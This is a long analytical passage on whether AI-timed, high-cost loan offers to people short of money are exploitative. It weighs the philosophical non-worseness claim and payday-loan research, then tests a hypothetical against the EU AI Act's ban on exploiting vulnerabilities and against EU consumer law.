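The 3:10 a.m. notification in the loan-offer example is plausibly both manipulative and exploitative. The tenant sees the offer but not why it arrived at that hour. The firm could remove the secrecy by explaining that it sends offers when people keep checking a low balance, but it would still be profiting from the tenant's fear about the rent. Manipulation may not require secrecy either. Franklin and colleagues give the guilt trip as an example of manipulation that works even though the victim can see it happening.

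### Can a bad deal be worse than no deal?

Defenders of high-priced lending can accept that B's loan is unfair and still ask why it is wrong to offer it. Wertheimer called the underlying argument the non-worseness claim. Applied to B, it has five premises:

1. The lender has no duty to lend to B at all.
2. B is better off with the €40 loan than with no loan.
3. B agrees voluntarily, and the lender neither threatens nor deceives B.
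4. The loan harms nobody else.
5. An act that benefits both parties with their consent, and harms no one, cannot be morally worse than a permissible alternative that benefits neither.

Lending to B at €40 therefore cannot be worse than turning B away. Since the lender is allowed to turn B away, condemning the loan seems odd.

Wertheimer was sceptical of the claim. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) used it to defend sellers who raise prices after a disaster, and argued that the common moral condemnation of them is largely mistaken. Zwolinski (2009) later conceded that the claim does not show that such sellers are virtuous, only that their conduct is permissible. The puzzle remains unsolved. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) describe a garment worker who accepts a hard, unsafe and badly paid job because she has no other way to support herself. They write that the employer seems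 to wrong her, but that it is not obvious how, since she would be considerably worse off without the job.

Some critics reject the first premise, arguing that if exploiting someone is no worse than walking away, walking away may be worse than it looked. This is convincing in the case of the pit, where walking away is also monstrous. It is less convincing for commercial lending, because few people think a lender must lend to everyone who asks.

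The fifth premise is the most disputed. In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) argues against it by comparing employment to baking a cake. If you bake a cake alone, you may give your neighbour as small a slice as you like. If you bake it together, your neighbour owns part of it, and the fact that you were free to choose another partner doesn't entitle you to set the shares alone. Kates argues that employers and workers also produce the proceeds together, so workers have a claim to a fair share even if they agreed to less.

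But borrowers are more like customers than bakers, and Kates admits that his argument does not clearly cover customers. People who buy water after a flood did not help to produce it, so on his account a high price does not exploit them, though it may be wrong for some other reason. His argument would apply to B only if borrowers help to create what the lender sells. The fair-price account avoids this problem because it depends only on what B would have paid without the special pressure.

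Another dispute is about consent. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases the weaker party's consent is morally valid, so these cases are not wrong. Kates replies that consent normally matters because people know their own interests and can act on their own values, but that workers who will starve if they hold out for more can do little to advance their interests or values by bargaining. He concludes only that their consent cannot settle whether the terms are fair, not that it is void.

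Defenders of the claim also argue that workers can give up any right to a fair wage to get the job. Kates answers that a worker who does so may weaken the position of others who would have held out for more. A pricing model that learns from its customers creates a similar problem for the fourth premise. When B accepts a fee of €40, the acceptance becomes training data, which can make the model more likely to quote €40 to the next person who resembles B. That person may then face a higher price because of an agreement they had no part in.

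Even if a deal is wrong, it does not follow that the state should forbid it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci, 2019) defends the view that employment can be wrongfully exploitative even where outsiders should not prevent it. Allen Wood warns that a ban may leave vulnerable people worse off than exploitation would. That depends on how the exploiter responds. If the law capped every fee in the pricing example at €20, the lender would still lend to B, earning €5, but would stop lending to C, on whom it would lose €15. A rule against raising the margin because of predicted need would cut B's fee and leave C's loan unchanged, whether or not that loan is good for C.

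The second premise is a factual claim. B may have options other than taking the loan or having no money, even if the loan may be the better of those two. Without the midnight notification, the tenant in the loan-offer example might have asked the landlord for three more days, or borrowed from a sister in the morning.

### Does high-cost credit harm borrowers?

The best-studied product of this kind is the American payday loan, a small loan that falls due on the borrower's next payday. It typically costs $15 per $100 for two weeks, or 391 per cent a year. In 2011–2012, US borrowers followed more than 80 per cent of payday loans with another loan within 30 days. Critics argue from these figures that the loans trap borrowers, while defenders argue that borrowers need the credit and know what it costs.

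Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, tested whether borrowers foresee how often they will borrow again. From January to March 2019, customers taking out loans at 41 shops of one Indiana lender estimated how likely they were to take another payday loan from any lender in the next eight weeks. The economists compared the answers of 1,205 borrowers with the lender's records and a statewide database. The average borrower predicted a 70 per cent chance of borrowing again. In the control group, which received no reward for staying out of debt, 74 per cent did.

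The gap was smaller than specialists had expected. The economists had asked 103 people with knowledge of payday lending or behavioural economics to guess the result, and on average they expected borrowers to underestimate their chance of borrowing again by 30 percentage points. The less experienced borrowers, who had taken no more than three loans from the lender in the previous six months and made up about a quarter of the sample, underestimated it by 20 points. The others were right on average.

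Payday borrowers can expect to borrow again and still want to stop. Allcott and colleagues measured this by asking how much guaranteed money customers would accept in place of a $100 reward for taking no payday loan for eight weeks. Suppose the reward would cut someone's chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 per cent. It is equivalent to giving the person $100 for certain and raising the price of the next loan by $100. The higher price costs the person about $100 × (0.70 + 0.50) / 2 = $60, so someone who has no wish to change and does not mind risk should value the reward at about $40. Borrowers valued it at 30 per cent more than this kind of calculation implies, although they disliked risk. They were willing to pay for help in avoiding future loans, and 54 per cent said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt.

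The economists used these results in a model of borrowing in which people give all later benefits less weight than immediate ones. They estimated that weight at between 0.74 and 0.83, where 1 would mean no extra preference for immediate benefits. In the model, a ban on payday loans makes borrowers worse off, because most of them anticipate the cost of repayment. Limits on repeat borrowing help under some assumptions, because they push borrowers to repay sooner, which borrowers themselves would prefer.

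These findings support the second premise of the non-worseness claim for experienced borrowers, but much less for new ones. They also come from a market without individual pricing, where the lender and its main competitors charged the legal maximum on every loan, so nobody was in B's position. Customers had chosen to visit a shop, whereas the app in the loan-offer example determines whom to approach and when. If people who misjudge their future borrowing are more profitable, a model could learn to target them, and the accurate forecasts of the average customer would be weak evidence about the people it selected.

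Other economists have studied how gaining or losing access to payday loans affects people, and Allcott and colleagues describe the results as a mix of positive and negative effects. *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (Melzer, 2011) compared low-income US households at different distances from a state that allowed payday lending, and found that access made it harder to pay rent, mortgage and utility bills. *Payday Loan Choices and Consequences* (Bhutta, Skiba and Tobacman, 2015) compared applicants just above and just below a lender's approval score, and found that access had almost no effect on later credit scores and other measures of financial well-being.

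Both findings can be true because Melzer measured hardship across households with access to loans, while Bhutta and colleagues measured the credit records of people near one lender's cutoff. A loan could make it harder to pay the electricity bill without changing a credit score that was already very low. Allcott and colleagues argue that studies of this kind cannot settle whether borrowers are better off overall, because it is unclear how to weigh different outcomes or account for unmeasured ones. Similarly, the Center for Responsible Lending's figures on repeat borrowing through cash-advance apps do not show how users would have fared without the apps.

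A ban that depends on harm, as the AI Act's does, is hard to apply to high-cost lending as such, because the evidence on whether these loans harm borrowers is mixed. An authority cannot presume harm from a high fee when a lender can cite studies in which similar loans did little or no damage. The authority needs evidence about the people a particular system selected and what would have happened to them otherwise.

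Averages can conceal the borrowers a loan harms. Suppose that 1,000 people in financial distress take out the same loan, which leaves 600 of them €50 better off and 400 of them €75 worse off. The total gains and total losses are both €30,000, so a study of the whole group would find an average effect of zero. If the 400 are also the ones who keep renewing, a model optimised for profit could send most of its offers to them.

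## The EU AI Act ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities, distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It contains no test of whether a price is fair and no general duty to protect people over whom one has power. A lender can therefore charge an unfair price without breaching the ban, and a lender that charges everyone the same price may still breach it.

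The usual breakdown of the ban into four conditions comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). All four must hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system exploits a vulnerability that is due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation.
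3. The exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the exploitation and the distortion, and between the distortion and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum counts this link as a fifth condition in its discussion of the neighbouring ban on manipulation.

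The guidelines do not bind courts, and on several points below they go further than the Act's wording. They are, however, the European Commission's current guidance, and its *AI Act* page still refers firms to them.

Two versions of the loan-offer example show how the conditions work. In each, an app lends to the benefit claimant, who has lived on €900 a month in means-tested benefits for six years. The firm behind the app knows from bank records that the claimant's income consists of benefits, and it uses a model to pick the hour when each user is most likely to accept a loan.

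- The rollover app lends €400 for a week at a fee of €20. Each time the loan falls due, it invites the user to pay the fee and keep the money for another week.
- The capped app lends €100 until payday for a fee of €5. It allows three loans a year and no renewals.

### Placing on the market, putting into service or use

A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, or starting to use one's own. The Act does not define use, but the European Commission takes it to include use at any time after launch and any misuse, foreseeable or not. The firms behind both apps built their models and run them on their own customers, so they easily meet this condition. A lender based outside the EU would also meet it if people in the EU received the offers.

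If the lender instead licensed its model from a software company whose contract forbids customers to target people on benefits, the contract would not protect the lender. The Commission gives a similar example of an employer who uses a system to read workers' emotions even though the supplier's terms forbid it. The software company's responsibility depends on how much control it has over the system's design and use.

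The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a system reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions, which have separate rules. The exemption covers a lender that trains a timing model on old records, but no longer applies once the lender tries the model on live customers. The Commission also expects firms to keep monitoring a system after launch. This matters for a model that retrains itself every week, because it could become prohibited within months even if nobody at the firm changed its code.

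### Exploiting a vulnerability

The European Commission defines exploitation as "objectively making use of" a vulnerability in a way that harms the exploited people or others. The word "objectively" puts the focus on what the system does rather than what its makers intended.

The Commission's definition differs from the philosophical accounts of exploitation in two ways. It does not mention gain, so the rollover app could exploit its users even if it lost money on them. It also requires harm, so it leaves out mutually beneficial exploitation, such as selling water to the lost hiker for $1,000. In the pricing example, borrower B pays €40 for a loan that costs the lender €15 to supply, but under the Commission's definition the lender exploits B only if the deal harms B.

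Having vulnerable customers is not enough either. The Commission considers that an app disabled people cannot operate does not exploit their disability, because it does not target that disability. By the same reasoning, an app that sends every user the same notice at noon does not use anyone's poverty, even if many of its users are poor. The rollover app and the capped app do, because they wait until the claimant's account is nearly empty.

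Bello y Villarino (2025), in *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement*, points out that the Act does not define exploitation, so it does not settle whether carelessness can count. He thinks reckless disregard for vulnerable people logically should. He is less sure about a firm that tested its system, but not thoroughly enough to discover the effect. The Commission's word "objectively" suggests that the firm's state of mind is irrelevant to exploitation, but what the firm could have foreseen matters when an authority assesses harm.

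### Material distortion of behaviour

Material distortion is a substantial effect on behaviour that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. The European Commission takes the concept from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. As under that directive, the effect need not have happened yet. The authority needs sufficient indications that it is likely, based on scientific knowledge and any available information about how the system influences real users.

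Distortion implies a comparison with what people would have done without the system. Suppose 1,000 claimants receive a midnight offer and 120 of them borrow. If 110 would have borrowed anyway, the system mainly predicted who would borrow and changed the behaviour of only ten people. If 20 would have borrowed anyway, it changed the behaviour of 100. The acceptance rate is 12 per cent in both cases, so it cannot show distortion by itself.

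When a system affects a group, the Commission asks how it would influence the group's average member. It accepts that this test may not work for highly personalised influence, in which case an authority may consider particular individuals. An app that picks the hour separately for each user is a good candidate for individual assessment.

#### Intent and effect

An authority can show that distortion was either the objective or the effect. According to the European Commission, the objective may be the provider's, the deployer's or the system's own, since the Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives. This objective differs from the "intended purpose" that a provider states in its manuals and sales material, where few firms would mention manipulation.

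Profit per notification is arguably an implicit objective of this kind, because reaching people when they cannot refuse is one way to increase it. But the authority does not have to prove this if it can show the effect. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot pushes some users into exercising without rest or water, and the provider has done nothing to prevent this, the system can fall under the manipulation ban even though the provider did not intend the result. The Commission interprets intent and effect in the same way for both bans.

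Intent is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, to meet this condition. It does not satisfy the others, so a firm that sets out to distort its customers' behaviour does not breach the ban if no significant harm is likely. The firm also does not have to intend the harm, as the Act's preamble explicitly states in a passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 29* page.

#### Informed but unable to refuse

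The manipulation ban in Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) has no such requirement. The European Commission explains that the vulnerabilities themselves reduce people's capacity to make informed decisions and force them into behaviour they cannot protect themselves from in the way other adults might.

The second part of this explanation matters most for people short of money. The claimant knows that the rollover app charges €20 a week. If the authority had to prove impaired understanding, the firm could answer that it had stated the fee in large print. That defence fails under Article 5(1)(b), because a person can be fully informed and still have no realistic way to refuse.

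The Commission says that the two bans share one concept of distortion, and elsewhere it associates that concept with "a degree of coercion, manipulation, or deception". The firm's lawyer could also argue, then, that a truthful, well-timed offer is none of these. But if courts required manipulation or deception under both bans, the difference in their wording would hardly matter, and a system that profits from desperation without hiding anything would escape both. The wording favours the claimant, though a court could decide otherwise.

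Suppose the rollover firm withheld its weekly invitations from a random group of users. Those users kept their loans for three weeks on average, while the others kept theirs for more than thirty. In a similar trial by the capped app, well-timed offers doubled the number of borrowers. On these facts, both apps substantially change what their users do.

### Significant harm

The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Financial and economic harm includes losing money, being shut out of financial services and economic instability. The Act does not define "significant" or set an amount in euros. The European Commission derives five considerations by analogy with other EU law, citing two environmental judgments of the Court of Justice:

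- **Severity.** An authority looks at how serious the observable effects are, including how different harms combine. Debt may bring anxiety and sleeplessness as well as a loss of money.
- **Context and cumulative effects.** The same fee does more damage to someone who is already behind with the rent, and repeated fees add up.
- **Scale and intensity.** It matters how far the harm extends, how strong it is and whether it affects many people.
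- **Vulnerability of the people affected.** A loss that most adults could absorb may be significant for people who have no savings.
- **Duration and reversibility.** Lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies. Brief and reversible harm may not, unless it happens often.

Where the harm is uncertain, the Commission recommends precaution for vulnerable groups.

If the claimant renews the rollover loan for a year, the fees come to 52 × €20 = €1,040, almost a tenth of an annual income of €10,800, and they still owe the €400. If the fees also put the claimant behind on rent and the landlord begins eviction proceedings, the financial harm is very clearly significant, because the loss is serious for this person, has built up over time and may lead to them losing their home.

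The capped app costs the same claimant at most €15 a year and each debt ends on payday, so it probably fails the test. It might pass if the authority could trace further damage to the loans, for instance if taking €105 out of a €900 benefit payment left the claimant unable to pay for electricity. The firm would reply that the €100 it lent had paid for the electricity in the first place. The Commission's treatment of a chatbot that helps people stop smoking gives this reply some support, because it weighs users' temporary discomfort against their long-term gain.

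A higher price can also be harmful without any debt. The Commission gives the example of insurance, where it says certain AI pricing practices exploit people's socio-economic situation by charging lower-income customers more for the same cover, which can burden them heavily and leave them exposed to financial shocks. It cites a 2023 report by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. The Commission does not distinguish here between a surcharge for higher risk, like borrower C's, and a surcharge for need, like borrower B's. It is also unclear whose behaviour such a price distorts. A driver who is legally required to have insurance pays the extra €15 a month and carries on as before. Distortion is easier to see when someone gives up cover they would otherwise have kept.

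### Foreseeable harm and preventive measures

The harm condition is met if harm is reasonably likely, even if none has occurred. To assess this, the European Commission considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. The standard is objective, so a firm cannot excuse itself by saying it did not check for likely harm. The Commission adds that a system's opacity may affect the finding on causation, but does not explain which side this would favour.

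It recommends three kinds of precaution: openness about how the system works and real control for users; compliance with other applicable laws; and good professional practice. The rollover firm could tell users why it sends invitations when it does and let them turn the invitations off. It could also refuse a fourth renewal, which would cost it more revenue and probably prevent more harm.

A firm is not responsible for harm caused by outside factors that it cannot control or reasonably foresee. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of private events unknown to the provider. The rollover firm did not make the claimant poor or set the rent, but it chose its customers because they were poor. It can hardly claim that the consequences of their poverty were unforeseeable.

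Bello y Villarino doubts that this exception fits a ban that firms must apply before releasing a system, and he asks who must prove that a factor lay outside the firm's control. Another difficulty is that Article 5(1)(b) covers a system that "causes" significant harm as well as one that is reasonably likely to, and makes no exception for firms that took care. Precautions that work make the harm unlikely, but if they fail, a court that followed the text closely could find a breach, while a court that followed the Commission would first ask whether the firm had done enough.

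"Reasonably likely" is also ambiguous when a system seriously harms only a few of its users. If one in fifty users who roll over a loan is evicted as a result, eviction is unlikely for any particular user, but about 200 evictions are practically certain among 10,000 such users. The Commission's chatbot example supports counting across all users, because it is enough in that example that "certain users" can be expected to follow the dangerous advice.

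### Small losses spread over many people

If the capped app had 200,000 users on benefits who each paid €15 a year, no individual would lose much, but the firm would collect €3 million a year from some of the poorest people in the country. Bello y Villarino says this pattern is particularly hard for authorities to identify.

The European Commission considers the number of people affected, among other factors, but insists that the individual effects "should be always material and significant in each case". This suggests that large numbers can aggravate a harm that is already significant for each victim, but cannot make many trivial losses add up to a significant one. The Act's wording also supports this reading, since Article 5(1)(b) refers to harm to "that person or another person", whereas Article 5(1)(a) adds "group of persons".

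An authority could cite Recital 29 in the Act's preamble, which also mentions harm to groups in connection with exploitation (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission relies on this to include wider social effects, such as worsening hardship in disadvantaged communities. But a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles, and the people affected by that hardship have already suffered individually. The capped app would probably still fall outside the ban.

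Small losses to one person can be added together, because the recital expressly includes "harms that may be accumulated over time". A €5 weekly fee comes to €260 a year, and the authority would not have to identify a single week in which the harm occurred.

Losses can also add up across several lenders. A claimant who owes €105 to each of six apps will lose €630 of the next €900 payment, although no single firm has charged more than €5. The Commission treats a person's existing state and the cumulative effect of multiple actions as part of the context. A firm that can see the other five debts in the claimant's bank records should therefore expect an authority to take them into account. A firm without access to those records could argue more plausibly that it could not have foreseen the result.

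### Exploitation or manipulation

A midnight loan offer may be manipulative as well as exploitative, and then either ban might apply. Article 5(1)(a) concerns the technique, which must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, while Article 5(1)(b) concerns the people affected. Where both seem to fit, the European Commission looks for the dominant aspect. Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the influence would work on people regardless of their vulnerabilities, as with a false countdown timer shown to all users. Article 5(1)(b) applies if the system targets one of the protected groups or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities, as with an invitation timed to the claimant's empty account.

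Under Article 5(1)(a), the authority need not show that anyone belongs to a protected group, but it must identify a forbidden technique and show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

The ban on manipulative techniques matters for the warehouse worker with €14 left before payday, whose situation may not be "specific" enough for Article 5(1)(b). The Commission's account of these techniques is broad enough that it might cover the worker's case. It includes techniques that exploit "situational factors", and a system can use one that no human intended, for instance one it learned from its training data. But the worker understands the loan and its price, so an authority would struggle to show that the app impaired an informed decision, unless it could persuade a court that being informed includes knowing why the offer came when it did. The Commission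 gives that argument some support, because it counts knowledge of the system's possible effects on one's own behaviour as part of an informed decision.

### Persuasion and ordinary advertising

Lawful persuasion falls outside both bans. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, and says it gives accurate information and respects a person's ability to choose. It may appeal to emotion as well as to reason. Manipulation usually works covertly and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Consent can also matter, so a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree.

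One of the Commission's examples of manipulation, which closely resembles the loan-offer example, is an advertising system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Both loan apps also make a hidden inference and choose a moment of weakness, though they do not raise the price. A firm might try to remove the secrecy by publishing an explanation of its timing model. That would help it under Article 5(1)(a), but much less under Article 5(1)(b), where the claimant's problem is a lack of money rather than information.

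Under the preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. The recital does not mention exploitation at this point, but the Commission extended the protection to the ban on exploitative practices. Personalising an advertisement is therefore not prohibited as such, but an advertiser whose system meets all four conditions cannot use the fact that advertising is common as a defence.

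The reference to compliance makes the AI Act partly dependent on other laws. The Commission considers that a firm is more likely to be persuading people if it respects data protection and consumer law, and is probably manipulating them if it circumvents those laws. An authority may therefore have to decide whether the rollover app's marketing was unfair under consumer law before it can reject the defence that the marketing was ordinary advertising.

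### How much the ban adds to existing law

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, predicted that the Act's bans on manipulative systems, including the one on exploiting vulnerabilities, might have little practical effect. They wrote that a cynic might think the Commission "more interested in prohibitions' rhetorical value than practical effect". They mainly criticized the harm requirement, which appeared to permit manipulation that was unlikely to harm an individual. They argued that harm can build up without any single event serious enough to cross a threshold, and compared this with the law on violence between partners, which increasingly looks at patterns of control instead of isolated assaults.

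They also found that the bans added little to EU law, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibited practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The draft covered more than consumer decisions, but its harm requirement offset much of this gain. Their third criticism was that the draft covered only systems that exploited people "in order to" distort their behaviour, an intent few vendors would admit to. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. As an alternative to a harm test, the two scholars pointed to Canadian privacy law, which allows a firm to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

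The final text addresses part of this criticism. It covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so a vendor's denial of intent matters less. It also recognises financial harm, a change the Future of Privacy Forum credits to the European Parliament, and the preamble now includes harm that accumulates over time. But legislators raised the threshold from "harm" in the draft to "significant harm". They also kept the harm requirement that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised, and did not adopt a reasonable-person test.

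The European Commission acknowledges that consumer law still has no such threshold, so a lender dealing with consumers may breach consumer law more easily than the AI Act. The AI Act adds most where consumer law has gaps. It applies to the company that supplies a harmful system as well as the trader who uses it, protects people outside consumer markets, and names economic situation as a ground of vulnerability, which Article 5(3) of the directive does not.

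Bello y Villarino reaches a similar view through a different argument. He writes that consumer law should, in principle, make the ban almost irrelevant to advertising. But he finds consumer law poorly suited in practice to systems that reach thousands of people at once, combine several weaknesses of the same person and tailor their approach so finely that no "average" consumer remains. He also thinks the ban is too vague to fill this gap on its own, because it defines neither exploitation nor significant harm.

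He suggests that authorities learn from private law, particularly a Spanish statute of 1908 against usury. Under that statute, a loan is void if its interest is far above the normal rate and clearly disproportionate, and the borrower accepted it because of distress, inexperience or limited mental capacity. The borrower then repays only the principal. The court examines the price and the borrower's situation, and need not ask whether the lender distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. Borrower B, who paid €25 above cost because the rent was due, might therefore have a better case under the statute than under the AI Act. The statute would be less useful against a lender that charged everyone a normal price and profited only from its timing.

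Nobody has much experience yet of how the ban works. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) reviewed 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission judged about 30 per cent relevant for closer analysis, and roughly two-thirds of those had some bearing on the Act's prohibitions. Press summaries of the incidents often contained too little detail to tell whether a prohibition applied. Most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of bans, largely because they had so few cases to learn from.

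The report suggests that the harm threshold will keep causing problems. Even AI systems built for scams and financial fraud fall under the bans only if an authority shows significant financial harm and a plausible causal link between the system and that harm. The European Commission intends to monitor how member states interpret significant financial harm. After some respondents to its consultation asked it to classify AI systems used in debt collection as high-risk, it will also monitor those systems, with particular attention to vulnerable consumers.

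## European and UK consumer law: unfair and aggressive practices

A benefit claimant who pays the capped app €15 a year probably does not suffer significant harm, so the AI Act's ban does not help them. Consumer law might help, because the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets no minimum level of harm. Courts and authorities can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof that anyone lost money or that the trader acted intentionally or carelessly.

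The directive applies before, during and after a sale. It covers decisions such as whether to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or use a contractual right, including decisions to do nothing. It therefore covers renewing a loan or failing to cancel one.

### Professional diligence and distortion

Under the general clause in Article 5(2), a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and also materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to.

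Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice, good faith or both. A common practice can still be dishonest, so a lender could not settle the matter by showing that all its competitors also send offers when accounts are nearly empty. The lender's own records may matter more. If they show that most people who borrow at midnight need another loan after payday, a lender that keeps sending midnight offers will find it hard to claim good faith. A breach of credit law would also count against the lender, because the directive's preamble treats a sector's mandatory rules as evidence of what diligence requires there.

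Distortion is harder to show. The directive defines it as appreciably impairing "the consumer's ability to make an informed decision", so that the consumer decides differently. The tenant in the loan-offer example knows what the loan costs and when it falls due. The firm can argue that its offer changed the tenant's decision without making it less informed. The preamble gives this defence some support because it accepts incentives that influence people without impairing informed choice.

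Consumer law thus sets a higher threshold for a breach than the AI Act on this point, but a lower one for harm. A rollover loan that the borrower fully understands but that ends in eviction might breach the AI Act without breaching the general clause. A capped loan with a confusing fee might breach only consumer law.

An authority could reply that an informed decision requires more than knowing the price. The directive's rules on misleading practices cover false statements about a trader's motives and the nature of the sales process. If the midnight notification told the tenant "we picked you because you're one of our best customers", when the model had picked them because they kept checking their balance, the message could be misleading. Saying nothing about the reason is easier to defend, because the authority would have to show that the average consumer needs this information and would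 probably have decided differently with it. That could be difficult, since the tenant's rent would still be due in the morning and they might well borrow anyway.

### The average consumer and the people a model selects

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, allowing for social, cultural and linguistic factors. According to the preamble, judges must decide for themselves how this consumer would typically react, rather than apply a statistical test.

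When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts and authorities assess its effect on the average member of that group rather than on the average consumer. This rule has no list of qualifying traits, unlike Article 5(3), which covers consumers who are vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity. If an authority can show that an app directs its offers at people who are short of money, it does not have to argue that poverty belongs on the Article 5(3) list.

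The group a court uses to assess a practice's effect can decide the case. Suppose an app has 10,000 users, and sending an offer at midnight instead of noon raises the acceptance rate from 2 to 3 per cent. Among the 500 users whose accounts are nearly empty, the rate rises from 4 to 16 per cent, and they take out 60 of the 100 extra loans. A judge who considered the ordinary user would see little effect, even though the chance of borrowing quadruples for users with nearly empty accounts. If the judge considered the smaller group instead, the firm would argue that its typical member's behaviour had not changed, because 84 per cent of the group refuse the midnight offer.

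The firm could also deny that it directs its offers at any group, since its model scores users individually and nobody at the firm ever described the people it wanted to reach. Mocanu and Sibony, in *EU consumer law meets digital twins*, explore the mismatch between the detailed digital profiles that traders hold of real consumers and the abstract figures that the law uses. A court could still infer the group from the results. If the 500 users with empty accounts receive most of the midnight offers, it would be odd to treat the practice as addressed to everyone.

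### Compass Banca

In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided on 14 November 2024, the Court of Justice considered how rational the average consumer is. Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered customers a personal loan together with an unrelated insurance policy. The Italian competition authority feared that customers would think they had to buy the insurance to get the loan, and ordered the bank to leave seven days between the signing of the two contracts. The Court called the practice "framing", but *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) points out that the word usually refers to a cognitive bias in which people respond differently to the same choice depending on how it is presented.

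Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the referring Italian court asked whether the average consumer should be treated as more than a perfectly rational economic agent. Scholars had long criticised this traditional model of the consumer, particularly for digital markets, where firms build their advantage over customers into the design of their services.

According to a summary of the Court's ruling in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), even a reasonably well-informed consumer's capacity to decide can be impaired, and courts may take cognitive biases into account. However, a risk of bias does not always mean that a practice materially distorts behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert add that distortion must be "duly established" in the specific case, and they call the judgment a cautious update. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, approves of some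 parts of the judgment and criticises others, but agrees that it lets courts consider the limits of real decision-making.

An authority investigating the loan-offer example would therefore need evidence about the app's own users, such as how they responded when the same offer arrived at noon. General research showing that tired or frightened people decide badly would not be enough. The firm probably already has the evidence, because a model can learn the best hour only from data on offers sent at different hours.

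The judgment helps less if the user has made no mistake. A user who thinks that insurance is compulsory is wrong, but a user who thinks they need €100 by morning may be right. Panic about the rent could count as an impairment of a tenant's capacity to decide, though the Court's reasoning fits less well if the tenant is desperate but thinking clearly.

The Italian authority's remedy, a waiting period, may be as useful to regulators as the Court's definition. A seven-day wait would make a payday advance useless to most borrowers, but an overnight wait would remove much of the advantage an app gains by sending offers at midnight.

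### Pressure and misfortune

A practice is aggressive under Article 8 if, through harassment, coercion or undue influence, it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The reference to freedom seems to fit the case of a consumer who understands the offer but cannot afford to refuse it.

One polite notification is neither harassment nor coercion, so the authority would have to prove undue influence. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines this as exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. This would again be hard to prove if the borrower was well informed.

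The firm could also argue that it applied no pressure, because the landlord set the deadline and the tenant could have dismissed the message. This argument is strongest for a first loan. A lender that already collects a user's wages every payday has more obvious power over that user, and ten notifications in one night are harder to present as free of pressure.

Article 9 lists factors that a court must take into account, including the timing and persistence of a practice. Article 9(c) adds the exploitation of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, if the trader knows of it and uses it to influence the decision. This factor is the authority's best answer to the argument about the landlord, because a trader that exploits a misfortune is usually relying on pressure that somebody or something else created.

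The requirement of gravity limits the provision's use, because being almost out of money before payday probably does not impair the judgement of a person who has often been in that position. But the misfortune can arise from the consumer's relationship with the trader. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, warn that personalised marketing can create new vulnerabilities. An example would be a user who is short of money every month because the app has just collected last month's advance.

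### Can a trader be aware of what only its model has detected?

Suppose the model gives the tenant a high score at 3:10 a.m. because the tenant has checked their balance nine times and the rent is due. No employee has seen the score or knows the tenant exists. Is the tenant's trouble a circumstance "of which the trader is aware" under Article 9(c)?

The firm can argue that it lacks the awareness Article 9(c) requires. Article 5(3) requires only that the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect on vulnerable consumers, so the legislators apparently wanted actual knowledge in Article 9(c). The directive defines a trader as a natural or legal person, including anyone acting on the trader's behalf, and software is not a person. On this reading, the firm knows only that it has a database and a program that ranks users by expected profit.

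The authority can answer that Article 9(c) refers to a circumstance and does not require the trader to know its cause. The firm holds the records of the balance checks and, if it has access to the account, the balance itself. A company with thousands of customers stores most of what it knows about them in files that no employee reads, and uses software to act on them. If awareness required an employee to look at each file, a lender could lawfully exploit misfortune on a large scale by automating the work, even though a shopkeeper who did the same to one customer would have the factor counted against them.

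The authority's argument is convincing when the data plainly show financial trouble, such as an overdrawn account or a returned rent payment, but weaker when they only suggest it. The nurse on night shifts may produce the same pattern as the tenant, so a high score alone hardly makes the firm aware of anyone's misfortune.

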